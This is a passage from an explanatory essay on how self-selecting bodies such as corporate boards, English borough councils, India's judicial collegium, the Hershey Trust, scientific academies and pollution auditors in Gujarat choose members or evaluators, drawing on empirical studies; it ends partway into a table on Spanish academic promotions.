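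If the percentages for white male judges stay fixed, the effect of a seat's previous holder fades over a few replacements. A seat that a white man has just left is 32 points more likely than other seats to go to a white man. At the replacement after that, the chances are about 70% and 59%, a gap of roughly 10 points, and one replacement later the gap is about 3 points. Federal judges serve for life, so even two replacements can take decades. The true effect may well be smaller, because the raw figures combine the 1940s, when nearly all judges were white men, with recent years.

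Chang and Kirgios controlled for other influences, including the president's party and the population of the judge's district. In the company data, they controlled for the board's size and existing diversity. Unmeasured influences, such as a shortage of suitable candidates in a particular field, could still have affected the results.

The experiments could rule those out. In the first two, 600 and 800 participants had to fill a place on a diverse six-person team at a consulting firm, choosing among a white man, a white woman and a Black man with equal qualifications. The experiments randomly varied what participants learned about the person leaving. Participants who heard that a Black colleague was leaving chose the Black candidate significantly more often, and since only that information differed, it must have caused the difference.

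Chang and Kirgios consider two explanations. *Impact aversion* is a wish to disturb the group's makeup and working relationships as little as possible. *Diversity loss aversion* means people mind losing diversity more than they value gaining it. Only impact aversion predicts that people will replace a white man with another white man, because someone who fears only a loss of diversity has no reason to.

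Judges and company directors showed the pattern for white men too, which favours impact aversion. But it disappeared for white men in the last two experiments. One compared the departure of a white man with that of someone whose race and sex participants did not know, and the other compared choosing a replacement with adding a new member. Kirgios suggests that participants may have assumed the unknown person was a white man, or may have wanted to look supportive of diversity to the researchers. Chang and Kirgios conclude that the evidence overall is broadly consistent with both explanations.

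The pattern appears among the judges even though they don't choose their colleagues, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Taking appointments away from incumbents would therefore not necessarily stop a group from reproducing its makeup. The pattern also doesn't have to be entrenchment, since the candidates in the experiments were equally qualified and nobody passed over a better one. It can also preserve change, because once a board has appointed its first woman, the pattern makes her seat less likely to go back to a man.

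### Taking the chief executive off the committee

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the two main US stock exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, wrote new rules, which the SEC approved in 2003. The rules required every board to have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors on its nominating, pay and audit committees. Nasdaq companies without a nominating committee could instead let a majority of their independent directors choose the nominees. Companies in which one person or group holds most of the votes are exempt from all but the audit committee requirement. The rules took effect in 2004 and 2005 and remain part of the exchanges' listing standards.

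Guo and Masulis studied 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. Many already met some of the requirements in 2001, while others had to change. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting the change at the first group from the change at the second to remove the effect of anything that affected all companies alike, such as the alarm after Enron. They also matched companies by industry and by how likely they had been to fall short of the requirements.

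At companies without a fully independent nominating committee, a drop in share performance from the top quarter's threshold to the bottom quarter's raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal by 1.7 percentage points before the new rule. The rule added about 2 points, roughly doubling the increase. The requirement for a majority of independent directors had a similar effect, adding 2.4 points to an earlier 1.5.

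Several details support a causal reading. The nominating committee mattered even at companies where independent directors already had a majority on the board, and it mattered more where the chief executive had sat on the committee. New rules on audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals. If the cause were simply more public pressure on companies that lagged behind, one would expect those rules to show a similar effect.

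More dismissals are not automatically better, because a board can be too quick to blame its chief executive for bad luck. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), an earlier account of the research, reports that share prices and operating results improved after forced departures at companies that had to change their boards. This is encouraging, but companies often recover somewhat after a terrible year, whoever is in charge.

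These results seem to conflict with those of Coles and colleagues, who used much the same reform and concluded that new directors weakened oversight. Guo and Masulis measured the overall effect of the rules on companies that had to change, and found that oversight became stricter. Coles and colleagues compared those companies with one another, and found that oversight was weakest afterwards where more of the board had joined under the current chief executive. The two findings can both be right if independent directors strengthen oversight, but do so less when they join under the current chief executive.

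The reform also left co-optation in place, because an independent nominating committee still consists of sitting directors. A chief executive can still suggest names to the committee. In 2011 investors criticised Hewlett-Packard after its new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, joined a special committee to find directors. The committee picked four candidates with professional ties to him. Ferri and colleagues found that executives still made a fifth of the director recommendations that companies disclosed in the 2010s.

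### Shareholders' nominees on the company's card

Proxy access would be a stronger check. It lets shareholders put their own candidates on the card that the company sends to every voter, which spares them much of the cost of a separate campaign. In August 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 to require proxy access at all US public companies. Shareholders who had held more than 3% of the shares for over three years, alone or as a group, could nominate candidates for up to a quarter of the seats.

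Opponents argued that union pension funds and others might use the right to pursue aims that other shareholders didn't have, and that good directors would refuse to serve if they had to compete for their seats. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, challenged the rule in court together with the US Chamber of Commerce. On 4 October 2010 the SEC unexpectedly put the rule on hold until the case was over.

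The surprise let Becker and colleagues test whether investors expected proxy access to be useful. If investors did, shares should have fallen most at companies whose owners were in a position to use it. Companies with high institutional ownership did indeed do worse that day than those with low institutional ownership, by 0.42 percentage points, or $42 million for a company worth $10 billion. Each additional 10 percentage points of shares held by activist institutions, which buy stakes and press for changes, was associated with a further drop of about 0.55%.

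One day's share prices could reflect unrelated news, so Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian (2012), in a later version of *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?*, looked at prices within the day and found that the loss came just after the SEC's announcement. They found a similar result on 22 July 2011, when a federal appeals court decided the case in favour of the Business Roundtable. Campbell and her co-authors found that the market reacted positively to the original announcement of the rule, especially at companies where the chief executive had more control.

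This is good causal evidence about what investors expected. It can't show whether directors nominated by shareholders would have run companies better, because the court's decision ended the rule before it took effect. Shareholders now have proxy access only where a company's bylaws provide it. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, has expressly allowed such bylaws since 2009. In the 2010 data, share prices fell less for Delaware companies, as one would expect if their shareholders already had another route to access.

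### One card for both sides

Until 2022, a shareholder voting by proxy in a contested election had to choose between two cards, one listing the company's slate and one listing the challenger's. Someone who liked six of the board's candidates and one of the challenger's had no convenient way to vote for all seven. The SEC's universal proxy card rules, in effect since 1 September 2022, require a card that lists every candidate, so shareholders can choose from both slates.

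Before the change, many people expected the universal proxy card to help challengers. In Fortune (2023), the head of an association of company directors warned that the new card, along with growing proxy access, would bring disorder to boardrooms. The law firm Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025) covers every late-stage contest at the 3,000 or so largest US companies in the five years before the rules and the three years after.

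According to a summary on a blog for deal lawyers, *UPC* (2025), challengers won at least one seat in 48% of elections under the new rules, up from 39%. They won exactly one seat in 24% of elections, up from 10%, and, by subtraction, two or more seats in 24%, down from 29%. Voters who can pick individuals appear more willing to add one outsider and less willing to hand over several seats.

FTI Consulting's *The Hidden Effects of Universal Proxy Cards* counted 15 full-scale contests in the first year of universal proxy cards, close to the median of 14 over the previous six years. Giblin and Black, in *Who Are the Real Winners Under UPC?*, suggest that challengers often face a higher bar now that voters compare candidates one by one.

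These figures don't isolate the card's effect. Challengers and boards adapt to the rules and settle most disputes before a vote, so the contests that reach a vote may differ in kind from those before 2022. There are also so few contests each year that a handful of unusual ones could shift the percentages.

Settlements matter more than votes. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) counts only one contest that had gone to a vote by 1 June 2026 at companies worth at least $250 million. In that contest, Ingles Markets shareholders elected the investor Summer Road's only nominee. Six other contests ended in settlements, and the activist got at least one seat in five of them.

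A board that settles with an investor threatening an election contest gives up a seat but keeps its majority and some say over who fills the seat. The formal model of members electing new members predicts that a comfortable majority will accept a good outsider more readily than a narrow one would. The threat of a contest may therefore bring new people onto a board at little risk to the incumbents, but only at companies where some investor has enough money at stake to make the threat.

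### The case for an insulated board

Some people may see patience in oversight that others consider weak. A chief executive who expects to lose the job after one bad year has little reason to start research that will take five years to produce results. Directors who know and trust the chief executive may be willing to wait.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards* offers evidence for this. It links co-opted boards to more innovation, which it studies through patents and citations, and attributes most of the effect to co-opted independent directors. Like Coles and colleagues, it finds that the chief executive's pay and job depended less on performance at companies with more of these directors. But it argues that some protection from the consequences of failure could be in shareholders' interest if innovation often fails for reasons beyond a manager's control. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*,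 a review of the field, describes both this favourable view and the critical view that co-opted directors fail to protect shareholders.

A chief executive may also earn directors' loyalty by performing well. Graham and colleagues found that board independence declined more after the company had done well. Directors who have watched someone succeed for several years know more about that person's ability, so it may be sensible for them to spend less time checking.

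The critics can also point to other behavior by insulated managers. Pan and co-authors (2013), cited by Coles and colleagues, found that investors reacted worse to a chief executive's acquisitions the longer that person had been in office, and that the decline was related to control over the board. Miah (2025) argues that co-opted boards also shield managers from takeovers, in which a buyer could replace the whole board, and links co-opted directors to higher executive pay and poor financial results. In that research, good governance and more diverse boards reduced the harm.

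Patience might produce better research and worse acquisitions at the same company. The evidence on innovation is also harder to interpret causally than the evidence on nominating committees, because a company with successful products may keep its chief executive for longer, which raises co-option. The 2002 reform might have helped separate cause from effect, but when Coles and colleagues used it to study capital spending, their estimate was too imprecise to show whether co-option had raised investment.

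## Town councils, courts, charities and academies that choose their own members

If a company's board keeps choosing weak directors, its share price may fall, and an investor may then contest seats on the board. Town councils, courts, schools for poor children and academies of sciences have no shares, so outsiders tend to learn of bad choices of members only when someone with legal powers investigates. Investigators usually have their own motives, so their findings need to be read with caution.

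### The English boroughs

In the early 1830s, about 250 towns in England and Wales had a corporation, a governing council created by royal charter. According to The Victorian Web, which reprints long extracts from the official report on the subject, in more than 180 of these towns only the corporation's own members could vote, and they normally re-elected themselves or brought in friends and relatives. The Whigs, the party of reform, widened the vote for Parliament in 1832 and then turned to the towns. In July 1833 they set up a royal commission, which investigated 285 towns and reported in 1835.

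The commissioners found that council members usually served for life, belonged to one party and systematically kept out people of other opinions. The councils had chosen hardly any Catholics or Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), though both groups were often numerous and wealthy and Parliament had recently lifted the legal bars against them.

This looks like entrenchment in the strict sense, because the commissioners also believed that the councils were missing out on better people. Some well-qualified men couldn't join because nobody left, some were rejected, and some refused to join because they disapproved of the system. The refusals are easy to overlook, because a council with a bad reputation attracts worse applicants, and its members can then truthfully say that nobody better came forward.

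The commissioners also said that many corporations, chartered to govern towns, now existed only to keep a party or a family in control of the town's seats in Parliament. A few councils still accepted that they held their property in trust for the public, but more regarded any public spending as their own generosity. The commissioners thought this attitude easily led to the belief that individual members could profit from the property, and one Cambridge councillor openly defended doing so.

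That account of value drift is plausible, but the commissioners mostly compared different towns in the same few years, so they inferred the sequence more than they observed it.

The commissioners also recorded exceptions that complicate the case against self-election. Corporations with no say in choosing members of Parliament generally governed best, including some whose members strictly elected themselves. They named Louth, Bideford, Stratford-upon-Avon and several other small towns. This fits Moisson and Tirole's model, in which majorities entrench themselves to keep control, because influence over a seat in Parliament made control of a town council very valuable.

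London was a different kind of exception. A large electorate chose its common council every year, yet the membership seldom changed. The commissioners praised this combination of experienced members and voters who could remove them. It weakens the continuity argument for self-selection, because London kept experienced members without it.

### How far to trust the commissioners

The inquiry was hostile to the corporations from the start. Tories, the Whigs' conservative opponents, controlled most of them. The commission's secretary, Joseph Parkes, was a radical solicitor. The encyclopedia entry *Municipal Corporations Act* describes him as the government's principal electoral manipulator and his conduct of the inquiry as partisan. Sparkes (2007), in *The Reform of Gloucester's Municipal Corporation in 1835*, counts only two non-radicals among the twenty commissioners who assisted Parkes and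 the chairman. Many of the others were Parkes's friends. Three commissioners refused to sign the final report.

Gloucester offers a rough test of the commissioners' fairness, because its self-elected corporation was Whig. Local people complained there too that the council excluded its political opponents. The two visiting commissioners called the charge unproven and said that, if true, it would reflect individual members' personal interests, not an abuse by the corporation. Their table of the city's accounts left out the years 1824 to 1828 and showed an average surplus of £207 a year. Sparkes restored the missing years and found an average deficit of £152 a year. The difference is small, but three of the five missing years had the largest shortfalls since 1814.

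Haste may explain part of this, since the same two men had begun work on another town only two days earlier. Still, their gentleness with a friendly council raises the suspicion that commissioners elsewhere were harsh with unfriendly ones. *The End of the Urban Ancient Regime in England*, a study of the reform, is more favourable, describing the reports on individual towns as detailed and accurate. The two judgements are compatible, because a report can describe a town's offices, charters and elections correctly and still exaggerate how badly its council behaved.

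The first elections held under the Municipal Corporations Act of September 1835 provide better evidence. The Act replaced 178 corporations with councils elected by men who paid local property taxes and had lived in or near the town for three years. Preston History's *Reforming Preston* gives the results for several towns, and Sparkes gives them for Gloucester.

| Town | Party that ran the old council | Liberals or Whigs elected | Tories elected |
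|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Tory | 42 | 6 |
| Liverpool | Tory | 43 | 5 |
| Leicester | Tory | 38 | 4 |
| Gloucester | Whig | 5 | 13 |
| Preston | Tory | 19 | 29 |

In four of these five towns the voters threw out the party that had been appointing itself. Gloucester matters most because its voters turned against a Whig council, unlike those in Leeds and Liverpool. A national mood in favour of the Liberals, as the Whigs and their allies came to be known, can't explain that result. Only nine of the council's 39 old members stood, and three won.

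Preston's voters kept the Tories in power. Ten members of the old corporation won seats, and the Tories held a majority on the council every year to 1860. Preston History attributes this to the strength of conservatism among the town's employers. So a self-elected council could have much the same politics as the people who were now allowed to vote. Few people were, however. In Gloucester, 892 men voted in the first election, and even in the 1850s fewer than 8% of residents had a vote. The results also measure how far voters agreed with councillors, not whether better councillors had been available.

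### What elections changed

Under the Act, councillors served three-year terms and a third retired each year. Councils had to have their accounts audited and let any voter inspect the minutes for a shilling. The power to choose the town's magistrates passed from the council to the Crown.

Some co-optation survived because amendments to the original bill added aldermen, one for every three councillors, whom the councillors elected for six years. In Gloucester the Tory councillors used this power to strengthen their majority, and twice voted down the old Whig mayor when a colleague proposed him. The new council also refused to admit a newspaper reporter to its meetings throughout 1836.

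Leicester gives a fuller picture of what happened after an old council was swept out. Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958) records that the old corporation had filled its own vacancies and was strongly Anglican. Of the 56 councillors and aldermen who took over, 40 were Dissenters. They found known debts of £22,700, nearly five years' income, including a £10,000 mortgage the old council had taken out to pay for bribery and other political expenses in the 1826 parliamentary election. That figure comes from the new council's finance committee, which had no reason to favour its predecessors, but a mortgage is easier to verify than a complaint about party spirit. By 1841 the council had paid off the debts, largely by selling land.

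The new members differed little from the old in occupation or social standing, although hosiery manufacturers became more prominent, with 19 of 56 seats compared with at least 12 of 66 before. The first seven mayors all belonged to the same Unitarian congregation. The council replaced a fiercely Tory town clerk with a solicitor who had advised the Liberals, and gave most of the minor posts to its own supporters. The Liberals then dominated Leicester's council for the rest of the century.

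The voters could have ended that dominance, but homophily clearly persisted after they began choosing the members. In Gloucester, by contrast, the Whigs and Liberals regained control in 1839, but the Tories had it back by 1854 and lost it again within a few years.

Reform was also slow to reach smaller places. Rothwell's *The Impact of the 1883 Municipal Corporations Act* describes how, nearly fifty years later, Parliament abolished 76 of the remaining 110 undemocratic corporations in small market towns and made 28 reform. In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, Chapman finds that between 1867 and 1900, extending the municipal vote from the rich to the middle class raised town spending on public goods, but extending it beyond about half of adult men lowered spending. Replacing the incumbents' choice with a vote therefore doesn't guarantee that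 a town will build public goods such as sewers, because voters have their own preferences.

### India's senior judges

The reformers of 1835 assumed that outsiders would choose better than incumbents. India's Supreme Court has argued that sitting judges would choose new judges better than outsiders, because the outsider most likely to choose them is the government, whose actions they have to review.

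Under India's constitution, the president appoints judges to the Supreme Court and the high courts after consulting the Chief Justice of India, among others. The president acts on ministers' advice, so for decades the government had the final say. In 1973 Indira Gandhi's government made A. N. Ray chief justice ahead of three more senior judges, all of whom had just ruled that Parliament could not amend the constitution in ways that destroy its basic structure. In 1977 it passed over H. R. Khanna for chief justice. He had been the only dissenter when the court refused to protect people detained without trial during the Emergency, when the government suspended many civil liberties. Both decisions looked like punishment, and people who argue that judges should choose judges rely heavily on them.

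In 1993 a nine-judge bench reinterpreted the duty to consult. It held that the chief justice's view, formed with two senior colleagues, should prevail over the government's. A 1998 opinion enlarged the group for Supreme Court appointments to the chief justice and the four next most senior judges, known as the collegium. The government can send a name back once, but if the collegium repeats its recommendation, the government is supposed to make the appointment.

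The collegium has an advantage in expertise because its members hear appeals from the high courts and have read the candidates' judgments. It is also an unusually pure case of co-optation, because the judges gained the power to choose their colleagues through their own interpretation of the constitution.

Parliament tried to take that power back in 2014. With almost no opposition, it passed an amendment creating a National Judicial Appointments Commission of six people: the chief justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". The prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition would jointly choose the eminent persons. Any two members could block a candidate, so the law minister and one eminent person could have vetoed someone all three judges wanted. In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck the amendment down by four votes to one.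 The majority held that judicial independence is part of the constitution's basic structure, and that judges must therefore have the decisive say in appointments.

The judges can be criticized for ruling on their own power, but no other court could have heard the case, and what happened in 1973 and 1977 makes their worry hard to dismiss. A different design might have addressed that worry, for example by giving judges a majority and removing the two-member veto.

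The lone dissenter, Justice Jasti Chelameswar, called the collegium's proceedings "absolutely opaque". Kurian Joseph, who voted with the majority, agreed that the system lacked transparency and accountability. This criticism carries more weight from two of the court's own judges than from a minister who wanted the collegium's power. In 2017 the collegium began to publish its recommendations with reasons, though the reasons later became less detailed.

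There is less evidence of entrenchment than one would expect from the debate about it. Outsiders cannot see everyone the collegium considered, so they cannot tell how often it passed over a better candidate. In September 2025 one of the Supreme Court's 34 judges was a woman, while women held roughly 14% of high court seats. That gap may be a sign of entrenchment, but the collegium draws mainly on the most senior high court judges, among whom the share of women is lower. The evidence of drift is even weaker. The judges' power over appointments has grown since 1950, but through published rulings rather than a drift in values.

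The collegium still chooses judges in 2026. The government's main check on it is to delay appointments, which it can do because it faces no enforceable deadline. In January 2023 the collegium repeated its recommendation of Saurabh Kirpal, an openly gay barrister, for the Delhi High Court, and published its answers to the government's objections. More than two years later the government had still not appointed him. By delaying, the executive can in practice still veto candidates without giving reasons, although the rulings of the 1990s were meant to remove its veto.

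### The Hershey Trust

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. He later gave it most of his fortune as shares in his company. The school now gives free schooling and housing to about 2,000 boys and girls from poor families. Its trust holds billions of dollars and most of the votes in the Hershey Company.

The school's trust owns the Hershey Trust Company, the separate firm that manages its money. The firm's directors therefore control the shares that elect them. The children, their parents and former pupils can't vote. The main outside check is Pennsylvania's attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts on behalf of the public. The attorneys general of other states do the same for the charity behind OpenAI.

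In July 2002 the board announced that it was looking for a buyer for the chocolate company. More than half of the trust's money was in that one company, so the board had a respectable case for selling. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary order. In September the board turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley and gave up on selling. Ten of its seventeen members left soon afterwards.

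Blocking the sale clearly showed the power of the outside check, but it is doubtful that it helped the children. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) studied the company's share price in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. News of the possible sale raised the price by over 25% more than market movements would predict, and the cancellation lowered it by almost 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and cost the trust about $850 million. Share prices don't measure what the town would have lost from a sale, but the trust exists for poor children, and the outside check seems to have protected other people at their expense.

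In 2002, after complaints from former pupils, the attorney general's office also secured an agreement with the board on admissions and conflicts of interest. A year later the attorney general and the board replaced it with a weaker one. The former pupils' association sued, but in 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the association had no right to bring the case. The attorney general's office was therefore the only outsider with the legal power to enforce the board's commitments, and it had already agreed to drop some of them.

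In 2010, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported that the trust had paid about $12 million for a struggling local golf course. The state investigated until 2013 and did not find that the board had broken the law, but it obtained new rules on pay, conflicts of interest and land purchases. After another investigation, a 2016 agreement limited board members to ten years and required several long-serving members to leave.

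These interventions changed who sat on the board, for how long and on what terms, but the remaining members still filled vacancies, and no pupil, parent or former pupil gained a vote. Three rounds of reform in fourteen years suggest that replacing members was not enough, though a sceptic could say that a rich, well-known trust will attract investigations whoever runs it.

The evidence for entrenchment here comes largely from an elected prosecutor, the press and angry former pupils, and the 2013 inquiry ended without a finding of illegality. It is stronger evidence of poor stewardship than of the board rejecting better candidates. The evidence of drift is firmer, and it suggests that outsiders were partly responsible. In 1963 the board obtained a court's permission to spend $50 million of the school's money on a medical school and hospital for Pennsylvania State University, and the attorney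 general at the time agreed. In 1999 the board proposed a research institute on child development, but the attorney general opposed it and the court refused. Neither case was strictly value drift, because the board openly proposed a change and a judge ruled on it. But a mission can also shift a long way over a century if it depends on who is attorney general.

### Academies that changed themselves

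Parliament forced the boroughs to change, and an attorney general forced the Hershey board to do the same. American academies have altered the pattern of their own elections while keeping control of them.

Members of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences nominate and elect new members. Both academies elected overwhelmingly men for most of the twentieth century. *Gender Gaps at the Academies* (Iriberri, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that women made up roughly 40% of those elected by about 2020. This increase alone doesn't show that the members' preferences had changed, because many more women had become scientists.

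To separate the two explanations, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues studied psychology, economics and mathematics in the published version of *Gender gaps at the academies* (2023). They identified the 13 to 16 journals in each field that mattered most to academy members, and built a yearly record of publications and citations for everyone who had published in them. This gave them a list of people the academies could have elected in each year from 1960 to 2019, which includes more than 92% of those actually elected. They then estimated a woman's chance of election relative to that of a man with a similar record.

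In psychology in the 1960s and 1970s, a woman was an estimated 0.48 times as likely to be elected as a comparable man. In the 2010s, she was an estimated 3.65 times as likely in psychology and 8.34 times as likely in economics. The psychology ratios come from coefficients of −0.726 and 1.294, which can be read as differences in the natural logarithm of the probability because election is so rare. The early estimates rest on very few women, and Card and colleagues could not rule out that the true gap in those years was zero. The recent estimates are much more secure.

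In economics, the share of women among new members began to climb steeply around 2010, reaching 30% at one academy and 55% at the other, while women still made up less than 5% of economists with at least fifteen papers in the leading journals.

These figures have two possible explanations. If journals hold women to a higher standard, or other researchers cite them less than they deserve, a woman with the same record as a man is probably the better scientist, and the academies may be correcting for that. Removing the estimated advantage entirely would require large increases in women's counted publications and citations: 73% in psychology, 104% in economics and 245% in mathematics. Alternatively, members may want more women for the sake of balance, perhaps to make up for the past. Card and colleagues note that the advantage is smallest in psychology, the field with the most women, as one would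 expect if members were aiming for similar numbers of men and women.

On either interpretation, the members' behaviour changed greatly. A constant bias in publishing could explain an advantage for women, but not a shift from a disadvantage to an advantage.

### How a nominating committee changed the vote

The two academies keep their nominations secret. The Econometric Society, an international body of economists whose Fellows elect new Fellows, gave researchers its confidential records. In *Gender Differences in Peer Recognition by Economists*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2021) combined these records with data on the careers of more than 40,000 economists.

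Between 1933 and 1979 the Fellows elected three women. A woman was about a quarter as likely to become a Fellow as a man with the same publications and citations. Without that disadvantage, the Fellows would have elected about 13 women. This is some of the most direct evidence of entrenchment in any self-electing body, because the researchers could count the people who were passed over and measure them by a standard the voters did not set. In the 2010s, however, a woman was about two and a half times as likely to be elected as a comparable man, and the Fellows elected 28 women, where equal treatment on the same measures would have produced about 12.

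A candidate must be nominated by three Fellows or by the society's nominating committee, and then win the support of at least 30% of those voting. In 2012 the society told the committee to give special consideration to women whom others might have overlooked. Women's share of nominees rose from 5.7% in 2006–2011 to 12.6% in 2012–2019, and their share of new Fellows rose from 5.6% to 19.3%. If women had kept their earlier rate of success in the vote, the extra nominations alone would have raised their share of new Fellows to about 12%, so the rest of the rise came from women doing better in the vote.

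The design of the ballot helped the committee's candidates. Until 2005 it was a paper list that did not identify them, though a separate document did. The society moved voting online in 2006 and began to mark the committee's candidates on the ballot. From 2007 to 2010, a Fellow could also vote for all of them by clicking one button. The society dropped the button because it gave those candidates too great an advantage, but kept the marks. The committee had been trying since the mid-1990s to bring in more economists from underrepresented parts of the world, with little effect. The candidates it nominated did much better once the ballot marked them.

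A committee that only proposes candidates can therefore steer a body of several hundred voters, if the voters can see its recommendations and tend to trust them. A committee that wanted to keep people out could use this influence just as effectively.

Card and colleagues do not credit the committee with the whole change. The two academies showed much the same shift over the same decades under their own procedures, and the later study could not detect a difference between them in how they treated women. Changing attitudes across the profession probably mattered more than any society's rules. The National Academies themselves also applied public pressure in a 2007 report, which asked honorary societies to review how they nominated and elected members.

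It also helps that incumbents have little to lose. A mathematician who votes for someone unlike herself gives up almost nothing, since membership is mainly an honour and there will be another election next year, whereas a town councillor who admitted an opponent in 1830 risked losing control of patronage and a seat in Parliament. Anyone can look up who has published what, so a pattern of passing people over is hard to hide once someone counts.

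Low-stakes co-optation doesn't always produce such a change. *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China* found that only 13 of the 103 biomedical scientists elected to China's two national academies between 2015 and 2024 were women, about the same proportion as among all 284 academicians in the study. Without a comparison of candidates' records, that figure can't show whether the academies passed over stronger female candidates or had few women to choose from.

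Personal ties still mattered at the Econometric Society even after the Fellows had changed their minds about gender. Among economists with similar publications and citations, those who had written a paper with a Fellow were more likely to be nominated, and those who had written one with a member of the nominating committee were more likely to get the committee's nomination. Controlling for these ties hardly changed the estimates for women.

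## What happens when evaluators are assigned or drawn by lot

Fellows of the Econometric Society who nominated their co-authors may have been doing favours for friends, or they may have known those economists' work unusually well. The two explanations are hard to separate using voting records, because good candidates tend to have more connections. A lottery makes this easier, because if chance decides who evaluates whom, a gap between candidates who drew a friend and similar candidates who didn't must be due to the friend. A lottery can also be a remedy, since it takes the choice of evaluator away from people with an interest in the result.

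### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. This differed from co-optation because the factories, rather than other auditors, chose the auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, and AI developers often choose the outsiders who test their models.

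An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the full set of visits, samples and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

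*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run together with the board. The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, and staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

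The colleges also checked a sample of factories that were still hiring their own auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious. Nearly three-quarters of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

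Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same factories.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore doesn't explain the result.

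About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

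The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions and most of them remained over the limit. Moderately dirty factories may have cut little because even an honest auditor's report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found it above ten times the limit.

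### Random assignment was only part of the package

The experiment can't show that random assignment produced these results, because every factory under the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately.

The study also provides some evidence on the other parts of the treatment. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, with no such jump elsewhere. This suggests that bonuses helped even after auditors had independent assignments and flat pay. It is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because something else could have changed when the second year began. There is also tentative evidence that repeat visits mattered, since auditors who had recently had a reading checked at an old-system factory became more accurate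 at other old-system factories.

Higher pay alone probably did little. Firms working under both systems had the extra income whichever factory they were visiting, yet still reported less pollution at the factories that had hired them. The prospect of losing well-paid work may have mattered more, but only if someone was checking their reports.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needed the others. If factories still choose their auditors, repeat visits do little, because a reputation for leniency brings in customers. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip the sampling. Without repeat visits, a factory can bribe whichever auditor it is assigned. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is based on incentives rather than measurement.

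Gujarat adopted most of the package. The research funder 3ie (2019) reports that in 2012 the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and checks by academic auditors, and that it put them into practice in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the state's software now assigns auditors automatically, so officials can't steer a friendly auditor to a particular factory either.

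National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment of auditors to projects, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme depends on the auditors' independence. If companies can submit reports from auditors they hired in place of reports from randomly assigned ones, the old conflict of interest will return.

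### Spanish professors and a drum of numbered balls

Auditors in Gujarat took measurements that a second auditor could repeat. Nobody can check a scholar's promise that way, so in academic promotions it is harder to tell a biased evaluator from a well-informed one.

In the 1990s Spain's universities gave 93% of their tenured posts to internal candidates. To make promotion fairer, the government introduced national exams, which ran from 2002 to 2006. There were about ten candidates for every post, and a committee of seven professors judged the candidates in each discipline. Once the list of applicants was final, ministry officials drew the committee from a drum that held one ball for each eligible professor.

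In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, an early draft of their research, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) examined 31,750 applications in 967 exams. For each application, they calculated the expected number of connected evaluators from the draw and subtracted it from the number actually drawn. This is like comparing two candidates whose former thesis advisers were both in the draw, but only one adviser was picked. Since both candidates had the same chance of having their adviser picked, any average difference in their success must be due to the adviser's presence.

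| Each additional connected evaluator | Effect on the chance of promotion (average 11%) | Later research record of those promoted (standard deviations) |
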